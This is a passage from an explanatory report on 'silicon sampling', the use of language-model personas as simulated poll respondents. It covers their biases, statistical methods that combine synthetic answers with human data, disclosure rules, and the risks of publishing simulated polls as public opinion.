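Some studies find that models exaggerate the differences between groups, as Pew did with its digital twins. Others, including Verasight's tests of GPT-5.4 and of the Senate races, find the differences too small. The studies used different personas, models and ways of answering:

| Test | What defined the groups | How the model answered | Differences between groups |
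|---|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | Party and race, with ideology also stated | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Mostly too large |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models | Group membership | Individual answers | About twice the real size |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models | Group membership | Individual answers | About 70% of the real size |
| Morris and colleagues | Party, predicted from other data | Probability of each answer | Too small |
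| Wang, Qwen | Country | One number | 22 to 28% of the real size |

How researchers read answers from a model can explain part of the disagreement. Taking only the most probable answer for each group exaggerates differences when the groups have opposite majorities and erases them when the majorities agree. Suppose 60 percent of city residents and 40 percent of rural residents support a car ban. The simulated groups will show 100 and 0 percent support, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 100. If 90 and 70 percent support better street lighting, both simulated groups will show 100 percent support, and the gap will disappear.

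The probabilities that models state tend to be too flat, which has a more uniform effect. If a model moves every percentage halfway toward 50, the city and rural figures become 55 and 45 percent for the car ban, and 70 and 60 percent for street lighting. Both gaps shrink from 20 points to 10. This fits the results of Morris and colleagues, who asked for probabilities and got estimates for both parties that were too close to an even split.

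But the readout can't be the only cause, because Grief-Albert and colleagues collected individual answers from both base and post-trained models, and the two kinds of model made opposite errors. Post-training pushes probabilities toward 0 or 100 percent, which can widen a gap much as choosing the most probable answer does.

The persona also matters. A model that is told someone's party can easily rely on it too much, but if the persona omits the party or gets it wrong, the difference between the simulated parties will shrink. For example, two parties' support for a policy might differ by 40 points, while a fifth of the personas on each side really describe supporters of the other party. Even if the model answers perfectly for every persona, the gap will fall to 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40, or 24 points. Some of the predicted personas in Morris and colleagues' test probably had this problem.

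Researchers also use "exaggerated" to mean different things. An effect measured in standard deviations grows when the spread shrinks, even if the difference in points is right. If the spread is 0.70 times its true size, the effect looks 1.43 times as large as it should. One researcher can therefore report an exaggerated effect where another would report an accurate gap from the same data.

This explains the American results fairly well, though nobody has confirmed it by varying the persona, the readout and the model together on the same questions. Wang's result is harder to explain. The models gave single numbers, were given each person's country and had been through post-training, yet the simulated differences between countries were only about a quarter of their real size. Perhaps small models only weakly associate most countries with particular opinions, or perhaps the bare number scales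 made the answers more alike.

### Whether better methods remove the distortions

Proponents of simulation don't dispute most of these errors. They argue that demographic personas are a crude method and that better ones are available. Park and colleagues make the best case for this by comparing different simulations of the same 1,052 people:

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Fine-tuned, with interview and survey | Real people |
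|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

The first two simulations used Claude Opus 5.5 and the third used Qwen3.5-27B. Detailed personas removed roughly half of each distortion in the table, but the remaining half is still enough to mislead a researcher about how opinions relate to each other. The added detail did not reduce the excessive rationality in economic games.

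Peng and colleagues found much less benefit from detailed personas. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Detailed twins scored 0.748, demographic personas 0.746 and the model with no persona 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The detail did help the twins rank people, raising the average correlation from 0.145 for demographic personas to 0.197 for detailed twins.

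The two studies most likely disagree because they differed in how closely the personas' information matched the questions. The personas in Park and colleagues' study covered much the same subjects as the survey, while those in Peng and colleagues' study were used to predict reactions to new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular news article. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion would not be worthwhile for questions about exercise. The two teams also used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

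Another proposed remedy is to reword the prompt. When Bisbee and colleagues began the persona with "I am" instead of "You are", the model exaggerated polarization less, but its average error got worse. Describing the ends of the scale in words helped Wang's models distinguish individuals, though the typical correlation rose only from 0.010 to 0.079. Asking for percentages can restore the spread that is lost when models give single answers, but often makes it too wide. Rewording is easy and worth trying, but a researcher needs human answers to find out which wording is better.

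Fine-tuning has the most impressive results in the table, but they depend on what the model learns from. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same open model with only demographics in the prompt, the spread stayed at 0.71 and the typical experimental effect fell to zero. Without other information about individuals, the model mostly learned to give the typical answer.

The successful version also learned from other participants' answers to the test questions, so it is better suited to filling in answers that some panel members skipped than to predicting answers to new questions. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers and tested it on new studies, it did no better overall than the model without fine-tuning.

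## Combining synthetic answers with human data

### Why more synthetic answers don't help

More synthetic answers reduce random error but not bias, as noted earlier. Suppose 40 percent of people support a policy and the model's answers average 60 percent. With *k* synthetic answers, the typical error in percentage points is

√(bias² + variance) = √(20² + 2,400/*k*).

The error is 20.6 points with 100 answers and 20.0 with 10,000, so the larger sample is barely more accurate. It looks more trustworthy, though, because the usual margin of error falls from about 10 points to 1.

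In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) work out how many synthetic answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleading. They take questions that people have already answered and find the largest number of synthetic answers at which the interval around the model's average still contains the human average on nearly every question. Because they deliberately widen the intervals, they then adjust this number to estimate how many human respondents the model is equivalent to.

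On Pew opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points. On school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils would, every model's answers were about as informative as those of 20 people or fewer. Newer models may do better, but researchers have to repeat the calculation for each model and each kind of question.

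### Measuring the error and subtracting it

A pollster who also interviews some real people can have the model answer as them and compare its answers with theirs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. The method extends the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for decades.

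Let *Y* be a person's real answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *f* be the model's answer for that person. The pollster has both for the *n* people she interviewed. For a much larger group of *N* people, such as those in a census file, she has only *f*. The estimate is

mean of *f* over the *N* people + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* people.

If the model's answers are 20 points too high on average, the first term is 20 points too high and the second is about −20, so the bias cancels. This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as its average error is about the same in both groups.

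The two groups are separate random samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

With a large enough *N*, the first term practically disappears, leaving the variance of the model's errors among the people interviewed. More synthetic answers cannot reduce this variance. An ordinary poll has a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*, so the correction improves on it only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers.

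That is a demanding requirement. If the synthetic answers vary as much as the real ones and have a correlation of ρ with them, then Var(*Y* − *f*) = 2(1 − ρ)Var(*Y*). Below a correlation of 0.5, the pollster would do better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's answers a weight, λ:

estimate = mean of *Y* over *n* + λ × (mean of *f* over *N* − mean of *f* over *n*).

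A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 gives an ordinary poll. The best weight is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)],

and the variance is then

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)].

The quantity in square brackets is never more than 1, so using the model with the best weight can't make the estimate less precise. But the pollster has to estimate that weight from her data, so the guarantee holds only for large samples.

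### A worked example

Suppose 500 people answer a question about banning cars from the city center, and 50 percent say yes. A model then generates synthetic answers for the same 500 people, of which 58 percent are yes, and for 20,000 people who represent the whole region, of which 60 percent are yes. For the 500 people, the correlation between real and synthetic answers is 0.5, which here means that the two match for about 75 people in 100.

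The original method gives 60 + (50 − 58), or 52 percent. The best weight is about 0.5, which gives 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 58), or 51 percent. The model's general tendency to exaggerate support cancels out. The remaining two-point difference between 60 and 58 suggests that, by chance, the 500 include slightly too many of the kinds of people who oppose the ban, and the weighted estimate corrects for half of that difference.

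Researchers express the gain in precision as an effective sample size, the number of people an ordinary poll would need for the same precision. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives it as approximately *n*/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in real answers that the predictions explain. A correlation of 0.5 gives an *R*² of 0.25, so the 500 interviews have an effective sample size of at most 500/0.75, or about 667. The margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.8.

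Weaker correlations add very little. For 500 interviews and unlimited synthetic answers that vary as much as real ones, the effective sample sizes are:

| Correlation | Best weight | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 | 278 |
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

The detailed digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of about 0.2 with their human counterparts. At that level, even an unlimited number of synthetic answers would add only as much information as 21 more interviews.

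### What the correction requires

Above all, the people interviewed must represent the population, after weighting if necessary. Suppose half the region's adults never answer polls, and the model overestimates support by 8 points among those who do and by 14 points among those who don't, for an average of 11. The pollster can observe only the 8-point error, so her estimate is still 3 points too high after the original correction. Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not repair bias from nonresponse. Proponents of silicon sampling hope to reach these missing people, but the pollster can't learn anything about them from the correction.

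The information about the two groups also has to match. If the survey records exact incomes but the census file gives only broad bands, the model may answer differently for identical people, in which case its errors will no longer cancel.

Finally, the model must not have been trained on the answers the pollster uses to correct it. Otherwise it will be unusually accurate for those 500 people, and she will underestimate its errors for everyone else.

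### How much researchers have gained

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) brought the method to social science. In this design, human answers are the standard and the model's answers are "potentially informative observations". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports an application to moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 model decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 percent. It also cites work by Krsteski and others, who used 100 human answers to correct synthetic ones in two large social surveys. This raised the effective sample size by up to 14 percent, the equivalent of 14 more people.

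Wei and Zhu ran a broader test with 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 government survey. For the large group without answers, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys:

| Average gain in effective sample size | Opinion questions | Health questions |
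|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so the language model's 2.8 percent gain is equivalent to about 100 interviews. Gains on individual items differed widely from the averages. With the statistical models, the gain was 34 to 36 percent for self-rated health and some measures of physical limitation and exercise, and 21 to 23 percent for a few items in the opinion survey, including marijuana legalization and home ownership. There was almost no gain for many political and moral attitudes.

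The personas in this test lacked party and ideology, the characteristics that have made synthetic respondents look most accurate, because the American Community Survey doesn't ask about them. This put the language models at a disadvantage. The models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are neither large nor new.

Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after accounting for age, education and race. A model can predict answers fairly well without predicting how they differ between two groups.

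In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka apply the same principle to randomized experiments. They use the model's predictions as extra measurements alongside people's responses, and have published software for the analysis.

### Dividing a limited number of human answers

A pollster with 500 interviews could use some of them to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct it. If she spends 100 on fine-tuning, only 400 remain for the correction. At the original correlation of 0.5, all 500 would have been worth 667. To reach 667 with 400, the correlation has to rise to

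√(1 − 400/667) = 0.63.

A hundred answers are unlikely to improve a model that much. Wei and Zhu trained a statistical model to predict how people rate their own health. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers was about 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. GPT-5-mini reached 0.44 without training on any of the survey's answers. A language model is therefore most useful for questions that earlier surveys haven't covered, and a pollster who has thousands of old answers should probably use a statistical model.

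Cross-fitting lets each interview serve both purposes. The researcher divides the interviews into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, predicts the answers in the fifth, and repeats this until every person has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that person's answer. Wei and Zhu's statistical models gained 6.5 percent on opinion questions and 9.8 percent on health questions this way, slightly less than with earlier surveys. Wei and Zhu note that the usual margin of error needs extra assumptions in this case, because the models that predict the interviewees' answers differ slightly from the one that predicts everyone else's.

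When a survey has several questions, the pollster can also vary how many people answer each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes assigning more people to questions where the model's errors vary more after the correction, and predicting that variation from older surveys with both human and synthetic answers. The total variance is lowest when the number of people per question is proportional to the square root of this error variance, so a question with four times the error variance of another should get twice as many people. The benefit depends on predicting which new questions will be hard for the model, which has been difficult so far.

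### Validating a model once and then trusting it

Many researchers instead use human data to show that a model reproduces some known results, and then rely on its uncorrected answers to new questions. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "heuristic" and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about people, however closely the model matched the known results.

Work by Ludwig and others sets out two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. The model must not have trained on the questions used to test it, or on similar ones, and its errors must not change the quantity being estimated. High accuracy doesn't ensure the second condition. In a simulation by Egami and others, a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly, but the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To show that the errors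 were harmless on a new question, a researcher would already need to know how people answer it.

Validating a model only against famous positive findings can hide how often it produces significant effects where human studies found no significant effect. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui and others used models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

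The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) also argues for correcting estimates instead of trusting a successful test. For example, validating Verasight's best pipeline on approval of Trump would have given no warning of its large error on the Venezuela question.

Validation can work if the researcher defines the full set of questions in advance and tests a random selection from it. The average error on the selected questions is then a fair estimate of the average error on the rest, even if the model has memorized some of the questions. The method by Huang, Wu and Wang similarly assumes that the new question resembles the ones with known answers. These guarantees apply to the average question, so the model could still be wrong about the one in tomorrow's poll. Prediction-powered inference measures the error on that question directly.

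### Is the correction worth the trouble?

The best argument for combining synthetic answers with human data is that nobody has to trust the model, because a bad model's answers get a weight near zero. A good model also saves money. In the moral dilemmas, 100,000 model decisions added as much precision as 1,275 human ones, or about 78 model decisions for each human decision. At Lam and colleagues' price of about one cent per synthetic respondent, those 78 would cost about 78 cents. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), the guide to their software, puts a typical human response at several dollars. The comparison is rough, because one person can make several decisions, but it suggests that the extra precision can be a bargain for someone already running a large study.

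Adding more model decisions soon brings little further gain, though. If the formula for a simple average applies, even an unlimited number would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

Hullman and colleagues object that once researchers have enough human data to estimate the model's error reliably, they may be just as happy with the human data alone. The correction also helps least with the small groups that pollsters most want to know more about. With 50 interviews and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls from 13.9 points to 12.0. With so few people, the estimated correction and its margin may also both be unreliable.

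Ordinary survey weighting may also have captured some of the gain already. If the weighted sample matches the population on every combination of characteristics in the personas, the model's average answer will be about the same for the sample and the population, and there is nothing left to adjust. To improve on weighting, the model has to use information about the population that the weights leave out.

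Better models should raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency limits how far it can rise. I therefore expect the correction to make good surveys somewhat cheaper, but not to make small ones much more informative.

### Choosing the result

Silicon sampling involves many choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can get very different answers for the same people. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. He varied the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the details in the persona, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. This gave 252 combinations, most of which were reasonably defensible.

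The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people. With samples of 85, random variation around the average result would produce a range of only about −0.1 to 0.5, so the choices clearly mattered. A researcher could have reported that belief in a just world goes with favoring white people, with favoring Black people, or that the two are unrelated.

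Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of whether a model reproduces the relationships among voters' characteristics and opinions. In the original simulation, the pattern of these relationships correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Of 66 new combinations of settings, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The best combination used GPT-3.5 Turbo with a high temperature and detailed personas, settings that had done rather badly on the two questionnaires. So researchers can't assume that settings that worked in one study will work in another.

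Choosing the best settings with human data can fail too. Cummins split the 85 people in half and picked the combination of settings that came closest to the human correlation in the first half, where it was off by only 0.003. In the second half it was off by 0.38, probably because the close match in the first half was luck. With the 500 voters, the match for the chosen settings fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

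Prediction-powered inference leaves much less room for this kind of choice. In the example with 500 interviews, the model's answers typically move the human result by about one point, so switching models can't turn a minority into a large majority. It could still raise a result from 49.5 percent to just over 50. A researcher who tries 50 prompts and reports the most convenient corrected estimate also makes the stated margin of error unreliable.

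### What to fix in advance and what to report

Cummins recommends that researchers decide, and ideally register publicly, what they will use the synthetic answers for, which human data they will compare them with, and how they will measure success. For a poll that combines human and synthetic answers, the plan should also fix:

- the exact model version, prompt, persona details, temperature and readout, and what happens when the model refuses to answer
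- which human answers will serve to choose or train the model, and which to correct it
- how the researcher will calculate the weight on the model's answers
- the questions and subgroups for which she will publish results

Cummins suggests running all the settings if several seem equally reasonable, and showing the full range of results, including the settings that produced unusable answers. Wei and Zhu propose publishing the human-only estimate next to the corrected one, with the gain in precision for each quantity. The report should also give the number of people who answered, how the pollster recruited them, and how much a simple statistical model would have gained from the same information.

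## Synthetic polls in the news, politics and business

### The Axios story

On March 19, the American news site Axios reported in *Olivia Walton* (2026) that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The story did not originally mention that the finding came from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people with AI. Axios has since identified Aaru as an AI simulation firm and added an editor's note about the change, but the sentence reporting the finding still refers to "a majority of people".

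Aaru's client was Heartland Forward, an Arkansas policy organization that wants to halve the US maternal death rate. Its press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), reports what "Americans" think and refers to a poll. The words "simulation-based polling methodology" appear only near the end, where Heartland Forward describes Aaru as "surveying general-population adults". A reporter could read these descriptions and still think that real people had answered the questions.

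Heartland Forward's results sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), puts trust in physicians at 52.6 percent and trust in nurses at 52.1 percent. It lists both as trusted "messengers", so the question was probably whom people would believe about maternal health, not whether they trust their own doctor. Both figures are less than three points above 50 percent, a very small margin for a simulation, since the strongest pipeline that Morris and colleagues tested missed by 6.6 points on average. Aaru may do better. Heartland Forward calls its data "exceptionally accurate", and the sheet claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, but it contains no test results.

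Nearly 60 percent of simulated respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and in rural areas the figure is 67.7 percent. These are Aaru's estimates of what real people would report, and health care was the subject with the largest errors in Morris and Leff's test.

On March 31, the Axios article *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated Heartland Forward's claim that 88 percent of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue, again without mentioning the simulation.

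The same campaign later commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters. Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare* reports that 77 percent initially said US maternal healthcare needs improvement. That figure is close to the simulated support of 76 to 79 percent for three policies, but it is weak evidence that Aaru's method works, because the questions were different and most people would have guessed that Americans favor helping mothers.

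### People and AI agents in one sample

Around the same time, a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, according to Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter on polls and forecasts. The agents made up 23 percent of the combined sample. If their answers were 10 points too high on average, simply pooling the two groups would raise the result by 2.3 points. Yet applying the usual formula to all 487 would reduce the margin of error from 5.1 points to 4.4, as if the pollster had interviewed 114 more people.

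The statistical correction from the previous section could legitimately make 373 interviews as informative as 487 if the model's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.48 or higher. Pooling skips that correction. Even Ben Warner, co-founder of the synthetic-respondent company Electric Twin, doesn't find pooling particularly defensible.

The polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne responded to both cases by excluding all fully synthetic and mixed polls. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), it argues that averaging works because different pollsters make different mistakes, whereas synthetic polls draw on similar models and similar text. If *m* polls each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two polls' errors is *r*, the variance of their average error is

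σ² × [1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)*r*].

If ten polls each have a typical error of 4 points and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 1.3 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 3.0 points, and adding more polls barely helps. FiftyPlusOne doesn't estimate this correlation, and real polls also have correlated errors, as when the Senate polls leaned toward Republicans together. The argument therefore depends on synthetic polls sharing more of their errors than real polls do, which is plausible because synthetic polls have common sources.

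### What the companies claim and what they publish

Aaru makes the boldest claims. In 2024, its co-founder Cameron Fink predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, and he has described the company's method as faster, cheaper and more accurate than polling. The claims about speed and cost are plausible, but Silver Bulletin found little evidence that the method is more accurate. Three days before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning, while Silver Bulletin's model, which uses real polls, gave her 48.2 percent. On the eve of the vote, Aaru had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. A report by Aaru and the consulting firm EY includes two cases in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark, but neither involved a prediction made in advance.

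Warner, more modestly, told Silver Bulletin that other data sources probably won't beat asking people how they will vote, but that his system would be useful for modeling turnout. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each respondent with different models and prompts, then averages them. Warner shared a comparison in which this method reproduced survey results more accurately than one from an academic paper. He argues that academics' failures don't prove that a company with more money and time will fail.

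Companies' claims about their synthetic respondents are hard to test. According to the consultancy Naxion's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, companies seldom offer their products for independent assessment, so researchers mostly evaluate synthetic respondents they have built themselves from general-purpose models. The results of those tests, whether good or poor, may not apply to commercial products, so good results can't support the companies' claims.

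Gallup, one of the oldest polling organizations, is testing the method with Simile, the company that three members of Park's team founded. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that researchers built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability-based panel. Marlar and Ritter describe early results as close enough to human answers to justify further work, particularly on topics related to the interviews, but give no accuracy figures. They also plan to measure how quickly the agents' predictions become less accurate as the world changes. Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates.

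Other large firms, including Ipsos and Qualtrics, are developing synthetic panels, according to Silver Bulletin. Qualtrics announced in March 2026 that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the polling company YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of synthetic responses, in 2024. The title quotes a Princeton researcher on combining real and synthetic respondents, which has mostly produced small gains so far.

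### Pollsters' positions and the new disclosure rules

Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion, though it does use it to help sort open-ended answers into categories and to write computer code. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. The research company Verian, in *What is "Synthetic Sample"*, accepts AI as a supplement to existing data but objects to purely synthetic samples, mainly because their makers rarely disclose the training data, prompts and settings. All three organizations conduct surveys and so have an interest in defending them, but their objections don't depend on that interest.

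The pollsters' association AAPOR changed its rules in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now includes these requirements:

- Only human beings count as "participants" or "respondents".
- Researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created with AI.
- They must identify AI-generated cases and explain how they produced them.
- If a sample combines people and AI, the description must make clear that not all the participants were human, and must give the number of human responses.
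- Researchers must disclose which tasks AI performed and what human oversight there was.

Under these rules, the maternal health results would not qualify as a poll. The sample of 373 people and 114 agents presumably could, because the code reserves the word "poll" for data that come primarily from people. The pollster would still have to disclose the mixture.

The code also requires researchers to try to correct clients who misrepresent their results. This matters because anyone between the company and the reader can drop the label. But AAPOR doesn't certify researchers, and its rules don't cover journalists, so a newspaper can still report a labeled simulation as what Americans think.

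### Measuring opinion or forecasting it

Weatherby and Recht attacked silicon sampling in a New York Times essay, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026). They point out that no people took part in creating the opinions Axios reported. In their view, an opinion that nobody expressed is not public opinion, even if the percentage turns out to be right.

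An article carried by the radio station AM 870 The Answer compares a survey to a thermometer. Nobody would trust a thermometer that used an AI model to estimate their temperature. The comparison oversimplifies polling, since pollsters also use statistical models to weight their samples and decide who is likely to vote. But a good poll, like a thermometer, can detect change. If many people change their minds tonight, a poll can show it tomorrow, while an AI model can't unless something in its data reflects the change.

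Silver makes a similar point about hard-to-reach people, such as young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past data but would miss a shift within the group. He concludes that cheaper modeling makes original interviews more valuable, because a campaign's rivals can buy the same model but won't have its interviews.

Defenders at Harvard's Ash Center reply that before answering, each AI agent could read the same current news and social media as people from the demographic group it represents. An agent might learn about a scandal this way, but not how people reacted to it, unless someone had already asked them. In the test by Morris and colleagues, adding current news made most answers worse.

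Other defenders accept that the outputs are forecasts and see nothing wrong with that. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation company Semilattice, told Key that people may come to trust them as they trust weather forecasts, because "when it says it'll rain, it mostly does." The analogy works for elections. Jonaitis and colleagues presented their simulated voters in a series called "Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections", so readers knew they were reading forecasts and could compare them with the results. For most opinion questions, though, the only way to check a forecast is to poll people.

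One objection would remain even if the forecasts became perfect. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center concedes that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but she values polls because they let people tell leaders about their hardships and what they want from government. A poll collects answers only from the people it reaches, but they can give answers that no one expected. The pollster Natalie Jackson mentions voters in Arizona and Nevada who supported both Trump and expanded abortion rights in 2024.

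The objection is a persuasive reason not to publish a simulation as public opinion. It matters little when a coffee company simulates customers to choose which three of 50 flavors to test on real people, provided the company knows how unreliable the simulation is.

### Simulated voters in campaigns and government

Key reports that political campaigns already use synthetic respondents to plan strategy, and that Aaru advertises its technology as "used to select candidates for office". The British company Prime Radiant is developing a tool that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street in a mayoral election. It is hard to know how common such uses are. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that any campaign using the method is keeping very quiet about it.

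In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his colleagues ask when political parties may use simulated focus groups. He told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that they started by asking whether such a simulation is really a microscope that improves research. That is a different question from whether synthetic polls are accurate. A focus group is a small discussion in which a moderator listens for people's reasons and the words they use, so it usually produces no percentage to check against a survey.

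A party could reasonably use a simulated group to find overlooked objections to a policy, because it can then ask voters about them. Concluding from the simulation that nobody objects would be much riskier. Hagner has heard that early experiments could not make synthetic respondents as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A party that tested a female candidate this way might badly underestimate the hostility she would face.

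Governments could also use synthetic polls to test a proposal such as a tax increase in private, rather than leaking it to see how people react, as ministers often seem to do. Key cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But Prime Radiant's co-founder says policymakers have very little interest in synthetic evidence because it lacks credibility.

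### Which harms have already happened

People already use simulated majorities in political arguments. In a press release section headed "A Clear National Mandate", Heartland Forward uses Aaru's simulated results to claim that support for maternal health measures holds "across political lines". It is still unknown whether such claims change anyone's opinion.

Fabricated polls can spread easily. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had made up polls in at least three states. One put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her rival. Her campaign shared it and the California Post covered it, according to *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an Associated Press story on the ABC News site. Neal Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that another of the firm's polls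 gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which she lost by half a point. Neither report describes the firm using AI respondents or presents evidence that the fake polls changed any votes.

The main polling aggregators ignored Median's results because the firm didn't provide basic information about its methods. Mary Radcliffe, who screens polls for FiftyPlusOne, admitted that plausible answers to her questions might have fooled her. A more careful fraudster could use a language model to invent those answers and thousands of individual responses to support them, though this too is conjecture.

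Some published results also simulate the opinions of minorities. In Aaru's results, 51.1 percent of simulated Black respondents and 28.8 percent of simulated white respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality. Black women face a much higher risk of maternal death, so the difference could be real. But a model that relied on stereotypes would also produce a difference, and the results sheet doesn't compare the simulated answers with those of real people. According to a reader's notes on the report by Rothschild and colleagues, AAPOR's task force considers replacing human respondents the riskiest use of AI in surveys, partly because the simulated answers are too uniform for marginalized groups and emotionally charged topics. Tests have repeatedly found errors of this kind, but nobody has yet traced a harmful decision to them.

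Profiling communities from their posts is technically possible. Wald and Pfahler trained one of their models on a Muslim forum to study bias, and a hostile government could train a similar model to find out which criticisms of the state the forum's members might support. The members would never have agreed to this, and the model might attribute opinions to them that none of them hold. Such persecution is conjecture for now, but AAPOR does warn, in a summary of its rule changes, that AI makes it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

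Campaigns routinely test messages, but simulated voters would let them try thousands of versions in secret, including lies they would hesitate to show a real focus group. The simulations' inaccuracy may offer voters little protection. Park and colleagues' twins greatly exaggerated the size of five experimental effects but ranked them well, and a manipulator mostly needs to know which messages work better than others. Five experiments are too few to show that this would work for political messages, and the use of simulated voters for manipulation remains conjecture.

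### When models learn from synthetic polls

Developers train new models on web text, which now includes sentences such as "88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue" with no sign that the figure came from a simulation. FiftyPlusOne warns of a feedback loop in which synthetic polls draw on other synthetic polls and the public's actual opinion gets lost.

Suppose true support for a policy stays at 50 percent and each model adds 5 points of its own error to whatever it has learned. The first synthetic poll reports 55 percent. If half the published polls are synthetic, the next model learns an average of 52.5 and reports 57.5, and the one after that reports 58.75. The error approaches

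*b* / (1 − *s*),

where *b* is the error each model adds and *s* is the synthetic share of published polls. Here the limit is 10 points. With a synthetic share of 10 percent it would be only 5.6 points, and with 80 percent it would be 25. The loop is therefore a minor problem as long as most published polls are real.

This calculation assumes that models learn the average of published polls, which is a considerable simplification. The loop is also still conjecture. There is better evidence that people write text for models to absorb. Neal Rothschild cites reporting in *The Atlantic* that companies fill the web with rankings that favor their own products, knowing that chatbots may repeat them. Advocacy groups could do the same with synthetic polls.

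### AI agents in surveys meant for people

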